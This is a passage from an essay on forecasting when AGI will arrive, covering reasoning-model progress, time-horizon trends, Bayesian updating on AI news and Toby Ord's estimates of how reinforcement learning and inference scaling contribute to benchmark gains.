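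Harth tried out successive models on a puzzle about seven cards in a circle, each with a number on it. The task is to find numbers such that four cards in a row each have two neighbours that match each other, and the other three each have two neighbours that differ. If every card is 0, all seven have matching neighbours, which is too many. Alternating 0 and 1 for six cards and making the last one 2 gives 0-1-0-1-0-1-2, which works because only the second to fifth cards have matching neighbours. Few people could see the answer at once, but many could reach it by trying something and correcting it.

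In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed the answer to the puzzle immediately and got it wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning and was occasionally right. DeepSeek's R1, which checks its conclusions and backtracks when they fail, solved the puzzle in early 2025.

Harth thought the progress in reasoning was real but that AGI was still far off. He estimated that o3 and DeepSeek's models could reliably manage about four reasoning steps in a row, each depending on the last, though he admitted he had made the number up. AGI, as he understands it, has to outperform what a smart person can work out in ten years. He expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months, so he roughly guessed that AGI was about 15 years away. One reason was that DeepSeek's R1 kept rechecking even the steps it had got right, which suggested to him that difficulty grows exponentially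 with the length of an argument. A commenter instead attributed the rechecking to R1's training, which doesn't reward short answers, and compared the model to a student who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour and spends the other two checking.

Greenblatt replied with a different measure, the time a task takes a skilled person. He estimated that AI could complete half of all mathematics tasks that take 30 minutes and half of all software tasks that take an hour. He thought these lengths were doubling about every four months, or every six to be conservative. Going from 30 minutes to 64 hours takes seven doublings, or three and a half years at the slower rate. Another commenter thought an hour was too generous for software and 15 minutes was closer. Starting from a quarter of the length would add only two doublings, or one year at the slower rate.

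Whether progress is linear or exponential depends largely on errors. A model that makes an uncorrected mistake in a fraction *e* of its steps has an even chance of getting through about 0.69/*e* steps. One mistake per 100 steps allows 69 steps, and one per 200 allows 138. Halving the error rate doubles that number of steps, so if companies can keep halving it at regular intervals, they get Greenblatt's exponential growth. Harth doubts that they can do this without something like the brain's machinery for assessment. Commenters asked why building this would take long once companies knew what was missing and had billions to spend on it. Harth answered that AI research began in 1956 and took 61 years to produce the transformer, though he didn't think 61 years was the right estimate for an assessor.

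Greenblatt's forecast has done well on software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes, which matches his starting point. Doubling every six months would have raised that to about four and a half hours after thirteen months, and doubling every four months to about nine and a half. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show whether the pace has continued.

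Greenblatt's slower rate implied that models would reach 64-hour mathematics tasks in about mid-2028. The famous proofs of 2026 suggest that they did so sooner, although a few successes don't establish a 50% success rate.

Harth's prediction about steps looks wrong for this kind of work. If the first four steps took about 20 months, from June 2023 to early 2025, the same rate would give about eight by late 2026, far too few to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But he had said from the start that mathematics problems involve the easiest kind of sequential reasoning. Sequential reasoning is harder when nobody can easily verify the steps, and perhaps hardest when progress requires inventing a new concept.

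Harth gives the example of a two-line algebra proof about abelian groups, which a language model can produce only because mathematicians did 99% of the work when they created the concepts it uses. He also thought that two or three years might mostly settle whether reasoning was a single trick that could quickly take models from four steps to a thousand. That period ends between early 2027 and early 2028. The evidence from work whose results can be checked already favours his critics, but the claim in his title, that AGI is unlikely within ten years, remains open until 2035.

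### Progress that leads somewhere else

Thane Ruthenis went further in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) and expected that no known method of improving language models would lead to AGI. He thought RL would make them reliable tools for particular tasks, but that they would fail outside those tasks. He noted that a model can be excellent at one task and bad at another so similar that any person who can do the first can do the second.

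His explanation is that a model can solve only the problems whose solutions are in its training data and others very similar to them. On this view, a model trained on the counting problem with 3 and 5 could also solve it with 4 and 7, but it might not notice that a company has counted the same customers twice because they appear on two mailing lists. More training increases the number of problems the model can solve, and people who don't know what was in the training data mistake this increase for a general ability. Long projects are especially hard because they become less and less like any solution the model has stored.

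Ruthenis expected somebody to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and thought that by default it would kill everyone within a year. His rough guess was that this would happen in 5 to 15 years, so his bear case is still a forecast of AGI between 2030 and 2040.

He made several predictions that can be checked. He thought AI would probably beat FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. Epoch AI added the hardest tier in July 2025, after he had written, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier and Epoch AI declared it saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). His main guess was about nine months too early for that tier.

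A more important prediction was that longer chains of thought would probably not lead to mathematics being "solved". He added that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. He didn't define "solved", so the prediction is hard to score. If it means proving famous conjectures that had gone unproved for generations, he was wrong, and by his own account the rest of his predictions may be invalid. If it also requires AI to choose the questions and invent the concepts, nobody has shown that AI can do this.

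Ruthenis also expected reports of AI making discoveries by itself to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. In one of his examples, scientists had chosen a problem because they already knew it had an easy answer, and he considered that choice about 90% of the work. This prediction failed in mathematics in 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture about the unit distance problem. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so nobody had picked the problem for its easy answer.

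Ruthenis was also too pessimistic about programming. In March 2025 he thought language models were as bad at staying on target through long tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5, and that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough. Greenblatt found that by 2026 AI could often complete massive programming tasks, at least when the results were easy to verify. Ruthenis could still be right about work that is harder to verify, since he had objected that METR's tasks were much tidier than real work.

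He also expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. Epoch AI found dramatic gains on benchmarks between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but these are little evidence of whether he was right about pretraining, because his prediction was about pretraining a model with roughly 100 times the computation of GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, and he had suspected that OpenAI would give the name to something other than a hundredfold larger model.

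He expected the probability of rival views to "evaporate" by the end of 2025. Many forecasters did postpone their predicted dates for AGI that year, but several reversed that change in response to the results of 2026. He also expects language models to be useful tools throughout the economy in the 2030s, without becoming AGI or leading to agents of broad scope.

It is unclear what should change his mind before then. One commenter complained that any system able to pass his tests would practically be AGI already, so the tests could give no early warning. Another defended him by saying that people have repeatedly chosen tests that seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess, and narrow programs have then passed them. If the defender is right, evidence against the bear case could come very late even if the case is wrong.

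The best reply to Ruthenis accepts much of his description of the models. A commenter compared them to a genius with severe amnesia and very little ability to stay on task. Such a person would be almost useless at work, but could become useful by gaining a working memory and some organisation, without becoming any cleverer. Language models might similarly need only a few additional parts, in which case the progress so far would count toward AGI.

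Ruthenis doubts that tinkering will supply what is missing, because aeroplanes didn't come from improving carriages, nor cars from improving horses. A critic answered that many small improvements can add up to a large one, citing 21 innovations that together cut the training time of a small language model to a fifteenth. The critic agreed that a technology with different origins often replaces the leading one, but said it usually starts out only slightly better, as cars were compared with horses in 1910. If AGI came from a new design in 2033, this critic would expect the design to appear around 2027 and overtake transformers around 2029, giving forecasters several years to notice it.

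## How the same evidence can support a nearer, a later or an unchanged date

Optimists and sceptics about AGI timelines mostly accept the same facts about progress in reasoning models. Whether this progress should make a forecaster expect AGI sooner depends on what she already expected, and on how likely she thinks the same progress would have been if AGI were still far away. Careful people can disagree widely about this without reasoning badly. But some common interpretations of the news are mistaken, and simple arithmetic can show which ones.

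### Two possible worlds

Suppose a forecaster thinks there are only two possibilities, both equally likely. Either the current approach to AI suffices and AGI arrives in 5 years, or it doesn't and AGI takes 20. Her average is therefore 12.5 years. (She can take an average because she gives no probability to "never".) She is about to find out whether models make fast progress in reasoning. She gives fast progress a probability of 0.8 if the current approach suffices and 0.4 if it doesn't.

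Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over the other. She multiplies her old odds by this ratio to get her new odds. Her odds started at 1 to 1, so fast progress raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3 that the current approach suffices. Her average falls to 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 20 = 10 years. If progress is slow, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. Her odds drop to 1 to 3, and her average rises to 16.25 years.

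Slow progress would move her date by 3.75 years and fast progress by only 2.5. But fast progress was the likelier result, with an overall probability of 0.6, and 0.6 × 2.5 equals 0.4 × 3.75. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this balance from the rules of probability. For any hypothesis H and possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E),

where P(H|E) is the probability of H after seeing E. The left side is what the forecaster believes now. The right side is the average of what she might believe after looking, weighted by how likely she is to end up believing it. If the right side were larger, she would already have a reason to believe H more strongly than she does.

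Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. A sceptic about AI makes the same mistake by taking a disappointing model as a sign that progress has stalled and an impressive one as a sign that companies are merely training for the tests. If impressive models are a reason to expect AGI later, then disappointing ones must be a reason to expect it sooner.

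Whether fast progress should move the date nearer or later depends on the two probabilities, and people can reasonably choose different ones. Someone who thinks fast progress was equally likely in both worlds has a ratio of 1 and stays at 12.5 years. Someone else may think that fast progress on checkable problems comes from training models on one skill after another, and that companies would do this mostly in a world where the current approach falls short. If she gives fast progress a probability of 0.4 in the first world and 0.8 in the second, her average rises to 15 years. These three people started with the same forecast and saw the same result, but now expect AGI in 10, 12.5 and 15 years.

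The original forecaster, now at 10 years, then learns that reasoning skills carry over poorly to other work. Given the fast progress she has already seen, she gives this finding a probability of 0.3 if the current approach suffices and 0.8 if it doesn't. Her odds that it suffices fall from 2:1 to 3:4, and her average rises to about 13.6 years. AGI now seems more than a year further off than before she saw any progress in reasoning. Both changes to her date were right, so the effect of reasoning models on her timeline depends on whether she counts only the test scores or also the poor carry-over.

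Published forecasts are harder to interpret because most forecasters quote a median, and the rule doesn't apply to medians. A median can jump a long way after a modest change of mind. This forecaster's median is 5 years after the first result and 20 after the second, although her probability that the current approach suffices has only gone from 67% to 43%. A median can even move in a predictable direction. Someone who puts 60% on the 5-year world has a median of 5, and any news will either leave it there or raise it to 20.

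### A stall after years of success

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* leaves out how likely each piece of news was, and it also treats two observations made years apart as opposites. The first was that pretraining produced great improvements up to GPT-4. In 2025, people thought they had discovered that *further* pretraining would bring less. Nobody discovered that pretraining had produced no great improvements up to GPT-4, which would be the opposite of the first observation, and the models that already existed were as good as before.

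Suppose that AGI is six steps away, and that each step takes 2 years if pretraining keeps working and 5 years if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives the two cases even odds expects AGI in year 21, the average of 12 and 30. Pretraining then delivers two steps in four years, which convinces her that it will keep working, so she now expects AGI in year 12. If pretraining stalls at that point, the remaining four steps will take 20 years, and her date moves to year 24. The success brought her date 9 years nearer, and the stall pushed it back 12 years, to 3 years later than her first estimate. Year 24 is still 6 years earlier than if pretraining had never worked, because the first two steps took 4 years instead of 10.

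The essay's practical advice still holds, since a 12-year delay is a large change to a forecast. How long the delay should be depends on what the forecaster thinks pretraining has to achieve. One commenter argued that it only has to produce base models good enough to automate AI research once RL is added. If two steps were enough for that, a stall after the second would hardly matter. The author partly agreed, since a stall matters less the closer AI already is to that point, but he still thought the update should be large.

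Another commenter pointed out that in 2020, people who argued from scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computation and data) claimed that making models bigger would be enough. Models did get a lot better, but partly for other reasons, including the training that follows pretraining. The improvement is weaker support for the theory because it came about differently from how the theory predicted. A forecaster who attributed all of it to size had already moved her predicted date for AGI too close, before anyone mentioned a stall.

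### Shortening and lengthening the list of bottlenecks

Many people think about when AGI will arrive by listing what is missing. Suppose a forecaster lists four bottlenecks and expects each to take 4 years, one after another, which puts AGI in year 16. Researchers then remove the first in 2 years, and she lowers her estimate for each of the other three to 3 years. Her forecast moves to year 2 + (3 × 3) = 11, five years earlier.

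But suppose that removing the first bottleneck also reveals two that she hadn't listed. Perhaps nobody could see that models were bad at learning on the job until they were good enough to be given one. Five bottlenecks are now left, and at three years each they put AGI in year 2 + 15 = 17. Progress has been twice as fast as she expected, but she still has to postpone her date. If there had been only one unlisted bottleneck, AGI would have come in year 14. So two people can agree that reasoning was a bottleneck, that it was removed quickly and that the rest will also go faster, but disagree about whether to move the date earlier or later because one of them has noticed one more problem.

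*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, estimates a date for AGI from the number of breakthroughs still needed and the time each one takes. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The author counted one major breakthrough, RL on chains of thought, in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. He thought AGI would take at least several more, and therefore at least twice as long again, so even in his fast scenario he had trouble imagining it before the end of 2028. In his slow scenario, such breakthroughs come only every few years. The arrival of reasoning models affects both parts of the estimate, because it leaves one fewer breakthrough to make and is also the main evidence of how long a breakthrough takes, although one case is a very small sample for judging that.

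Adding up the waits also assumes that researchers work on one bottleneck at a time. If they work on all four at once and solve them in years 2, 6, 9 and 16, AGI arrives in year 16. The early success doesn't change that date unless it reveals something about the last bottleneck. A forecaster who thinks that physical skill or learning on the job will take longest could reasonably keep the same date even after models master mathematics.

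### When the date should stay where it is

A forecast can also stay the same because the forecaster already expected the news. Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He lists the discoveries that led to today's language models, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to chain of thought in 2024. Anyone who had studied such a list in 2022 would have expected it to get longer. On his account, new paradigms have mattered because they let companies keep scaling after an old method stopped turning computation into results efficiently. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out ideas they already have, and then progress at the old rate. He therefore recommends extending the current trend, whether or not language models can become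 AGI.

Alexander was mainly answering people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait for one with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has already lasted *t* years will probably last about another *t*. A formula that reproduces his figures puts the chance of waiting at least *s* more years at *t*/(*t* + *s*). The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine more years. The chance of waiting at least three more years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes sooner. Deep learning was sixteen years old, so an advance as big as that has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. He notes that people who think language models are enough expect AGI in roughly the same time.

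These numbers depend heavily on which discoveries are grouped together as equally big. If chain of thought was as big an advance as the transformer, the current wait has lasted only two years, and the formula gives a 25% chance of another such advance within eight months. A new paradigm may not be enough for AGI, though. If the next one has an even chance of being enough, the 25% becomes about 12% for AGI, before allowing for the time it takes to develop the idea. Alexander thinks this time would be short, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which companies have now done.

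Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argued in January 2026 that opinion had swung wildly while AI had kept getting a bit more useful every month. A few weeks later, opinion swung back towards very short timelines, and he thought it was probably overshooting again. He suggested that steady progress can look sudden because adoption jumps once a technology is good enough to be worth using at work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, complicates the simplest form of this view. Wiblin reports that the best score rose twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Someone who had based her forecast on the earlier, slower trend should now expect AGI sooner, unless she has reason to think the faster pace is temporary. Wiblin suspected that much of any speed-up came from using more compute at inference, which companies can't keep increasing so quickly. He also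 thought the data for 2022 and 2023 were too sparse to rule out a constant rate of improvement throughout.

A forecaster who leaves her AGI date unchanged after o1 because companies always find something new to scale should be ready to postpone it by years the first time they don't. Suppose she had been 95% sure that companies would find a new method by 2025 if the current approach suffices, and 85% sure if it doesn't. When reasoning models arrive, her average estimate falls only from 12.5 years to 12.1. If no new method had arrived, it would have risen to 16.25.

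### When moving the goalposts is fair

People who expect AGI soon often complain that sceptics set AI a new test each time it passes one. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel admitted to doing this and defended it. If he had seen Gemini 3, Google's model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that there was more to intelligence, and to people's jobs, than he had realised.

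Patel describes this as learning that his old definition of AGI was too narrow. The change is easier to defend if the definition stays fixed and the tests are treated as predictors of it. Suppose the target is automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and a forecaster was 80% confident that any model able to pass a certain set of professional exams would be close to that. A model passes and turns out not to be close. She can fairly say so, because the exams were only a way to predict how close a model was to the target, and they predicted it badly. But if she then names a new test with the same 80% confidence, she has ignored her own record. After several such failures, she should say that she doesn't know which test would be enough. This uncertainty should also widen the early part of her timeline, since the last bottleneck may be one she never listed or one that has already gone.

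Patel predicted that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work, and that he would again be naming further things AI still needed. A forecaster who expects to find more bottlenecks has to allow for them in today's date. Suppose that each bottleneck researchers remove reveals half a new one on average. Four listed bottlenecks then become eight in total (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on), and at 4 years each, a consistent forecaster predicts AGI in year 32 from the start, rather than year 16. If new bottlenecks appear at the expected rate, her date doesn't change. Patel's forecast at the time, another decade or two, left room for surprises like this. A forecaster should worry if she counts only the bottlenecks she can see, postpones AGI when more appear, and then goes back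 to counting only those she can see.

A sceptic who discards a test after AI passes it is moving the goalposts unfairly if he wouldn't have discarded it while AI was failing. If he cited bad arithmetic in 2023 as evidence that language models couldn't reason, he can't treat a famous proof in 2026 as irrelevant to reasoning. He can say he has since learned that performance in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in other work, but then he should discount the bad arithmetic of 2023 for the same reason.

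### What buyers and AI companies reveal by their behaviour

Because tests keep failing as measures of AGI, Patel chose revenue, which nobody had designed as a test. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, so he reasoned that AI able to do their jobs would bring in trillions. He rejected the usual objection that businesses adopt new technology slowly, calling it "cope". He argued that companies hire people all the time, despite the risk that comes from not knowing who is good. AI that could do the job would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and every copy would be as good as the one already tested.

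*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* is more cautious. Regulation or entrenched interests could keep AI out of much of the economy without delaying AGI, unless they also slowed AI development. But if ordinary inertia keeps AI out, that may mean it still can't adapt to a workplace as a new employee would. Low revenue is therefore fairly good evidence that AGI hasn't arrived. It is much weaker evidence about whether AGI is three or fifteen years away, because in either case revenue could stay low until shortly before AGI arrives.

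AI companies' purchases are evidence about when AGI will arrive only to the extent that the companies would have bought something else if the date were different. Spending on training environments, for example, can pay off soon whether AGI is near or far. Suppose a company would spend this much with probability 0.9 if AGI were 20 years off and 0.7 if it were 5 years off. A forecaster who thought the two dates equally likely, and so expected AGI in 12.5 years, would move to about 13.4. For her to move to 18.5, the second probability would have to be 0.1, meaning that companies close to AGI would rarely spend this much on environments. Even these figures are generous, because companies can only act on their own forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

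The same reasoning applies to the research that companies choose to do. Alexander thinks they won't risk much on new paradigms while language models still improve with scale. If he is right, they would stay with language models whether or not these can become AGI, so their choice is almost no evidence either way. The essay on indicators lists fast-growing spending on data centres as a sign of a short timeline, partly because it reflects the companies' confidence. But a company could be just as confident of selling a very profitable product that falls well short of AGI. We would learn more if a company stopped buying environments for office work while its models kept gaining new office skills, because that would make little sense unless the models had begun to learn the skills by themselves.

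### Changes of mind that a forecaster can see coming

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) is about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but its argument applies equally to dates. Carlsmith noticed that people, himself included, became much more worried whenever an impressive new model came out, even when they had expected it to be impressive.

People can sometimes reasonably predict which way they will change their minds. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and who would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate of the risk today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She has an 80% chance of raising it by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32, so the average change is zero even though she can predict the likely direction.

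This limits how often a probability can rise a lot. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If the chance of doubling were 60%, the average future probability would be 1.2 times the present one even if it fell to zero in every other case. Greenblatt's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 nearly doubled during 2026. That rise was within the limit, but he would have been inconsistent if he had thought beforehand that his probability would probably double.

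Carlsmith's remedy is to imagine the future evidence and ask what one would believe on seeing it. In an earlier report he had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of less than 8% if such AI were built. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that risk would warrant, so the 5% was too low.

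Someone can do the same exercise with a date. Suppose that in 2024 a sceptic expects AGI in 2040 on average, but says he would change this to 2032 if AI proved a famous conjecture within two years. If he thinks there is an even chance of that happening, he is consistent only if he would move his date to 2048 when it doesn't. If he would still say 2040, his date today should already be 2036, the average of 2032 and 2040.

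Carlsmith thinks this is hard because people often accept a conclusion without feeling that it is real. A friend had told him that many intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had agreed. Months later he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation too. Apart from a picture, the paper contained almost nothing he hadn't expected. A demonstration of a new model can make AGI seem nearer in the same way. But when AI does something that people once thought would transform the world, and their own lives stay the same, they may decide that it can't have been so important.

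It isn't obvious that you should always defer to your later, more vivid reaction. Your future self has to be better informed, not just more excited. Carlsmith's counterexample is someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate now. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the philosophical version of the principle, on which you should believe what you expect your future self to believe, unless that self has lost information.

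A forecast date can also slip predictably just because time passes without AGI. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that if something has a small chance of happening each year up to a fixed date, every uneventful year should lower the probability that it happens by then. Suppose instead that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before. The average wait is then always 10 years. Each year there is a 90% chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the forecast date slips by one year, and a 10% chance that it arrives nine years earlier than forecast. A forecaster could therefore say for a decade that AGI is ten years away without making a mistake. Her 10% rate could still be wrong, though, and the longer the wait goes on, the more reason she has to doubt it.

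### How much movement is too much

An outsider can check whether a forecaster overreacts without knowing how strong her evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. They measure *movement* as the sum of squared changes in a probability *p*, and *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

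Suppose someone watching two coin tosses wants to know whether both will come up heads. Her initial estimate is 25%. If the first coin shows tails, her estimate falls to 0%, and her movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it shows heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 0.1875. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and ends at zero.

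A few large swings prove very little about one person. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin show that total movement (the sum of the squared changes) should exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds 0.16, so passing that limit would take about 17 swings. They suspect from simulations that the true limit is about half as high. Regular oscillation looks suspicious sooner. Another of Carlsmith's commenters calculated that someone at 20% can be at most 2/3 sure of going to 30% next, and someone at 30% can be at most 7/8 sure of going back to 20%, so the probability of ten full rounds should be below 0.5%.

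The check doesn't work directly on dates, because a date has no natural scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of average forecasts, however wild, could come from correct updating if the forecaster was uncertain enough. One has to compare the movement with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the two-worlds example the variance starts at 7.5² = 56.25. The first piece of news has an expected squared movement of 0.6 × 2.5² + 0.4 × 3.75² = 9.375, and the variance falls by exactly that amount on average. The Metaculus date for strong AGI moved 28 months later during 2025. If the forecasters' uncertainty had a standard deviation of eight years, the square of that movement was less than a tenth of their variance, which isn't an extravagant response to a year of news. (This is only a rough comparison, because the result is about averages and Metaculus publishes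 a median.)

Real forecasters seem to revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, passed the test on average once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

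*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports, from an experiment and from betting and financial market data, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Nobody has shown that AGI forecasters do the same. If they do, they probably overreact to each new model, since companies now release several a season and one more is seldom much of a surprise. They would also underreact to rare, highly informative results, such as a clear demonstration that skills do or don't carry over to other tasks.

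### Tests for a reasonable reading

Anyone who claims that progress in reasoning has changed the date of AGI should have answers to these questions:

1. Where would the date have gone if the result had been the opposite? If it would have moved in the same direction, the result isn't evidence.
2. How likely was the result if AGI is close, and how likely if it is far off? Many arguments give only one of these.
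3. Had the forecaster already expected it? If so, she should hardly move, however impressive the demonstration.
4. Has she counted the disappointments from the same period along with the successes, or the other way round?
5. If her list of bottlenecks has changed, does the new date allow for others that nobody has noticed yet?
6. Is she still forecasting the same milestone, and has her whole distribution moved or only the median?
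7. Did she say in advance what would change her mind? *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* did so in early 2025. The signs of a short timeline were to include reasoning that improved on tasks without clear right answers, people giving AI steadily longer jobs, and at least one fundamentally new technique a year. If the benefits stayed mostly within mathematics, science and coding, that would point to a long one.

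## Where the gains came from and whether they can continue

A company can get better answers from a model by letting it think 30 times longer, but it can't keep doing this, because a second increase of the same size would make each answer 900 times as expensive as the original. RL has a similar limit, because companies can't keep scaling it up as quickly once it costs as much as pretraining. If most of the progress since o1 came from increases like these, people who extrapolate the trend will expect AGI too soon.

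Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that the gains came largely from longer chains of thought. He estimated how large that share was, and how much companies would have to increase reinforcement learning to keep up the pace.

### Better answers or longer ones

Ord wanted to know how much of the improvement would remain if a reasoning model's answers were kept to the same length as those of the model it was trained from. He used data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI. Like them, he assumed that Anthropic had trained it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

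He plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens in each answer, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning model's scores at different thinking lengths form roughly a straight line, and the older model's score is a little below it. The vertical gap is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from longer chains of thought, which move the model further along the line.

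| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer chains were about 30 times as long as the shorter ones. Ho and Berg had attributed about half the gain to RL and half to longer chains, because they counted everything the reasoning model gained with its thinking switched off as an effect of RL. But even in that mode, its answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so some of that gain came from length.

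The figures come from one pair of models, and a straight-line fit can't continue past 100%. Ord also tried S-shaped curves for the Mock AIME, and the gain at equal length was still by far the smaller part of the total gain.

A harder problem is that the effects of RL and longer chains of thought can't simply be added together, because the older model couldn't make good use of a long chain. Suppose the older model scores 40% however long it thinks, while the reasoning model scores 46% at the same length and 74% at 30 times the length. Removing the longer chains would then eliminate 28 of the 34 points gained, but removing the RL would eliminate all 34. Ord accepts that RL made the long chains useful. His split shows that people pay for most of the gain each time they use the model, not that RL did little.

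### The millionfold estimate

Ord's second estimate starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Each shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, over a roughly hundredfold increase in computation.

1. A hundredfold increase in inference took the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL took it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the computation.
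2. OpenAI's graph for o3 fits this. Over four tenfold increases in RL, the score rose from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI also used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. In general, the factor for RL is about the square of the factor for inference.
3. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Two earlier estimates, one of them by Epoch AI, suggest that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference to get the same benefit. The square of 1,000 is a million.

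Ord thinks the computation used for RL had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 but had at most doubled the cost of training a model, because it started from almost nothing. A chart xAI presented in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used as much computation for RL as for pretraining. If so, a further tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total by 5.5 (from 2 units to 11). A further millionfold increase would require replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, then running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

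Part of the explanation is how little a model learns from each attempt. When a program marks an attempt right or wrong, the verdict carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

At the 25% success rate in the counting example, a verdict provides 0.81 bits of information on average. At 1% it provides only 0.08, because the program nearly always returns the expected verdict. The model may have to write 10,000 tokens to get that verdict, whereas 10,000 tokens of pretraining text provide 10,000 separate corrections. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. Longer tasks widen the gap, because a week of work still ends in one verdict. But the ratio may exaggerate RL's disadvantage, since a bit about whether a whole solution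 works may be far more useful than another correction about the wording of a forum comment.

The evidence for the figure of a million is thin. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 graphs, and that Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Small errors matter a lot because they affect the exponent. If RL took one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the million would fall to about 32,000. If the 1,000 in the last step were also 300, it would fall to about 5,000.

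Better methods can change the slope too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which Epoch AI cites, describes a training recipe that improved performance more than twice as steeply as a common alternative, though with far less computation than OpenAI used. If OpenAI doubled its slope, scaling RL would be as efficient as scaling inference, and a gain equal to one GPT generation would take 1,000 times more RL compute. That would still be very expensive for a company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining. Ord's conclusion that the cheap gains were nearly over is therefore much better supported than his numerical estimate.

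### How quickly expensive abilities become cheap

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that those outputs cost money. It disagrees mainly about how long they will stay expensive. It estimates "very roughly" that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

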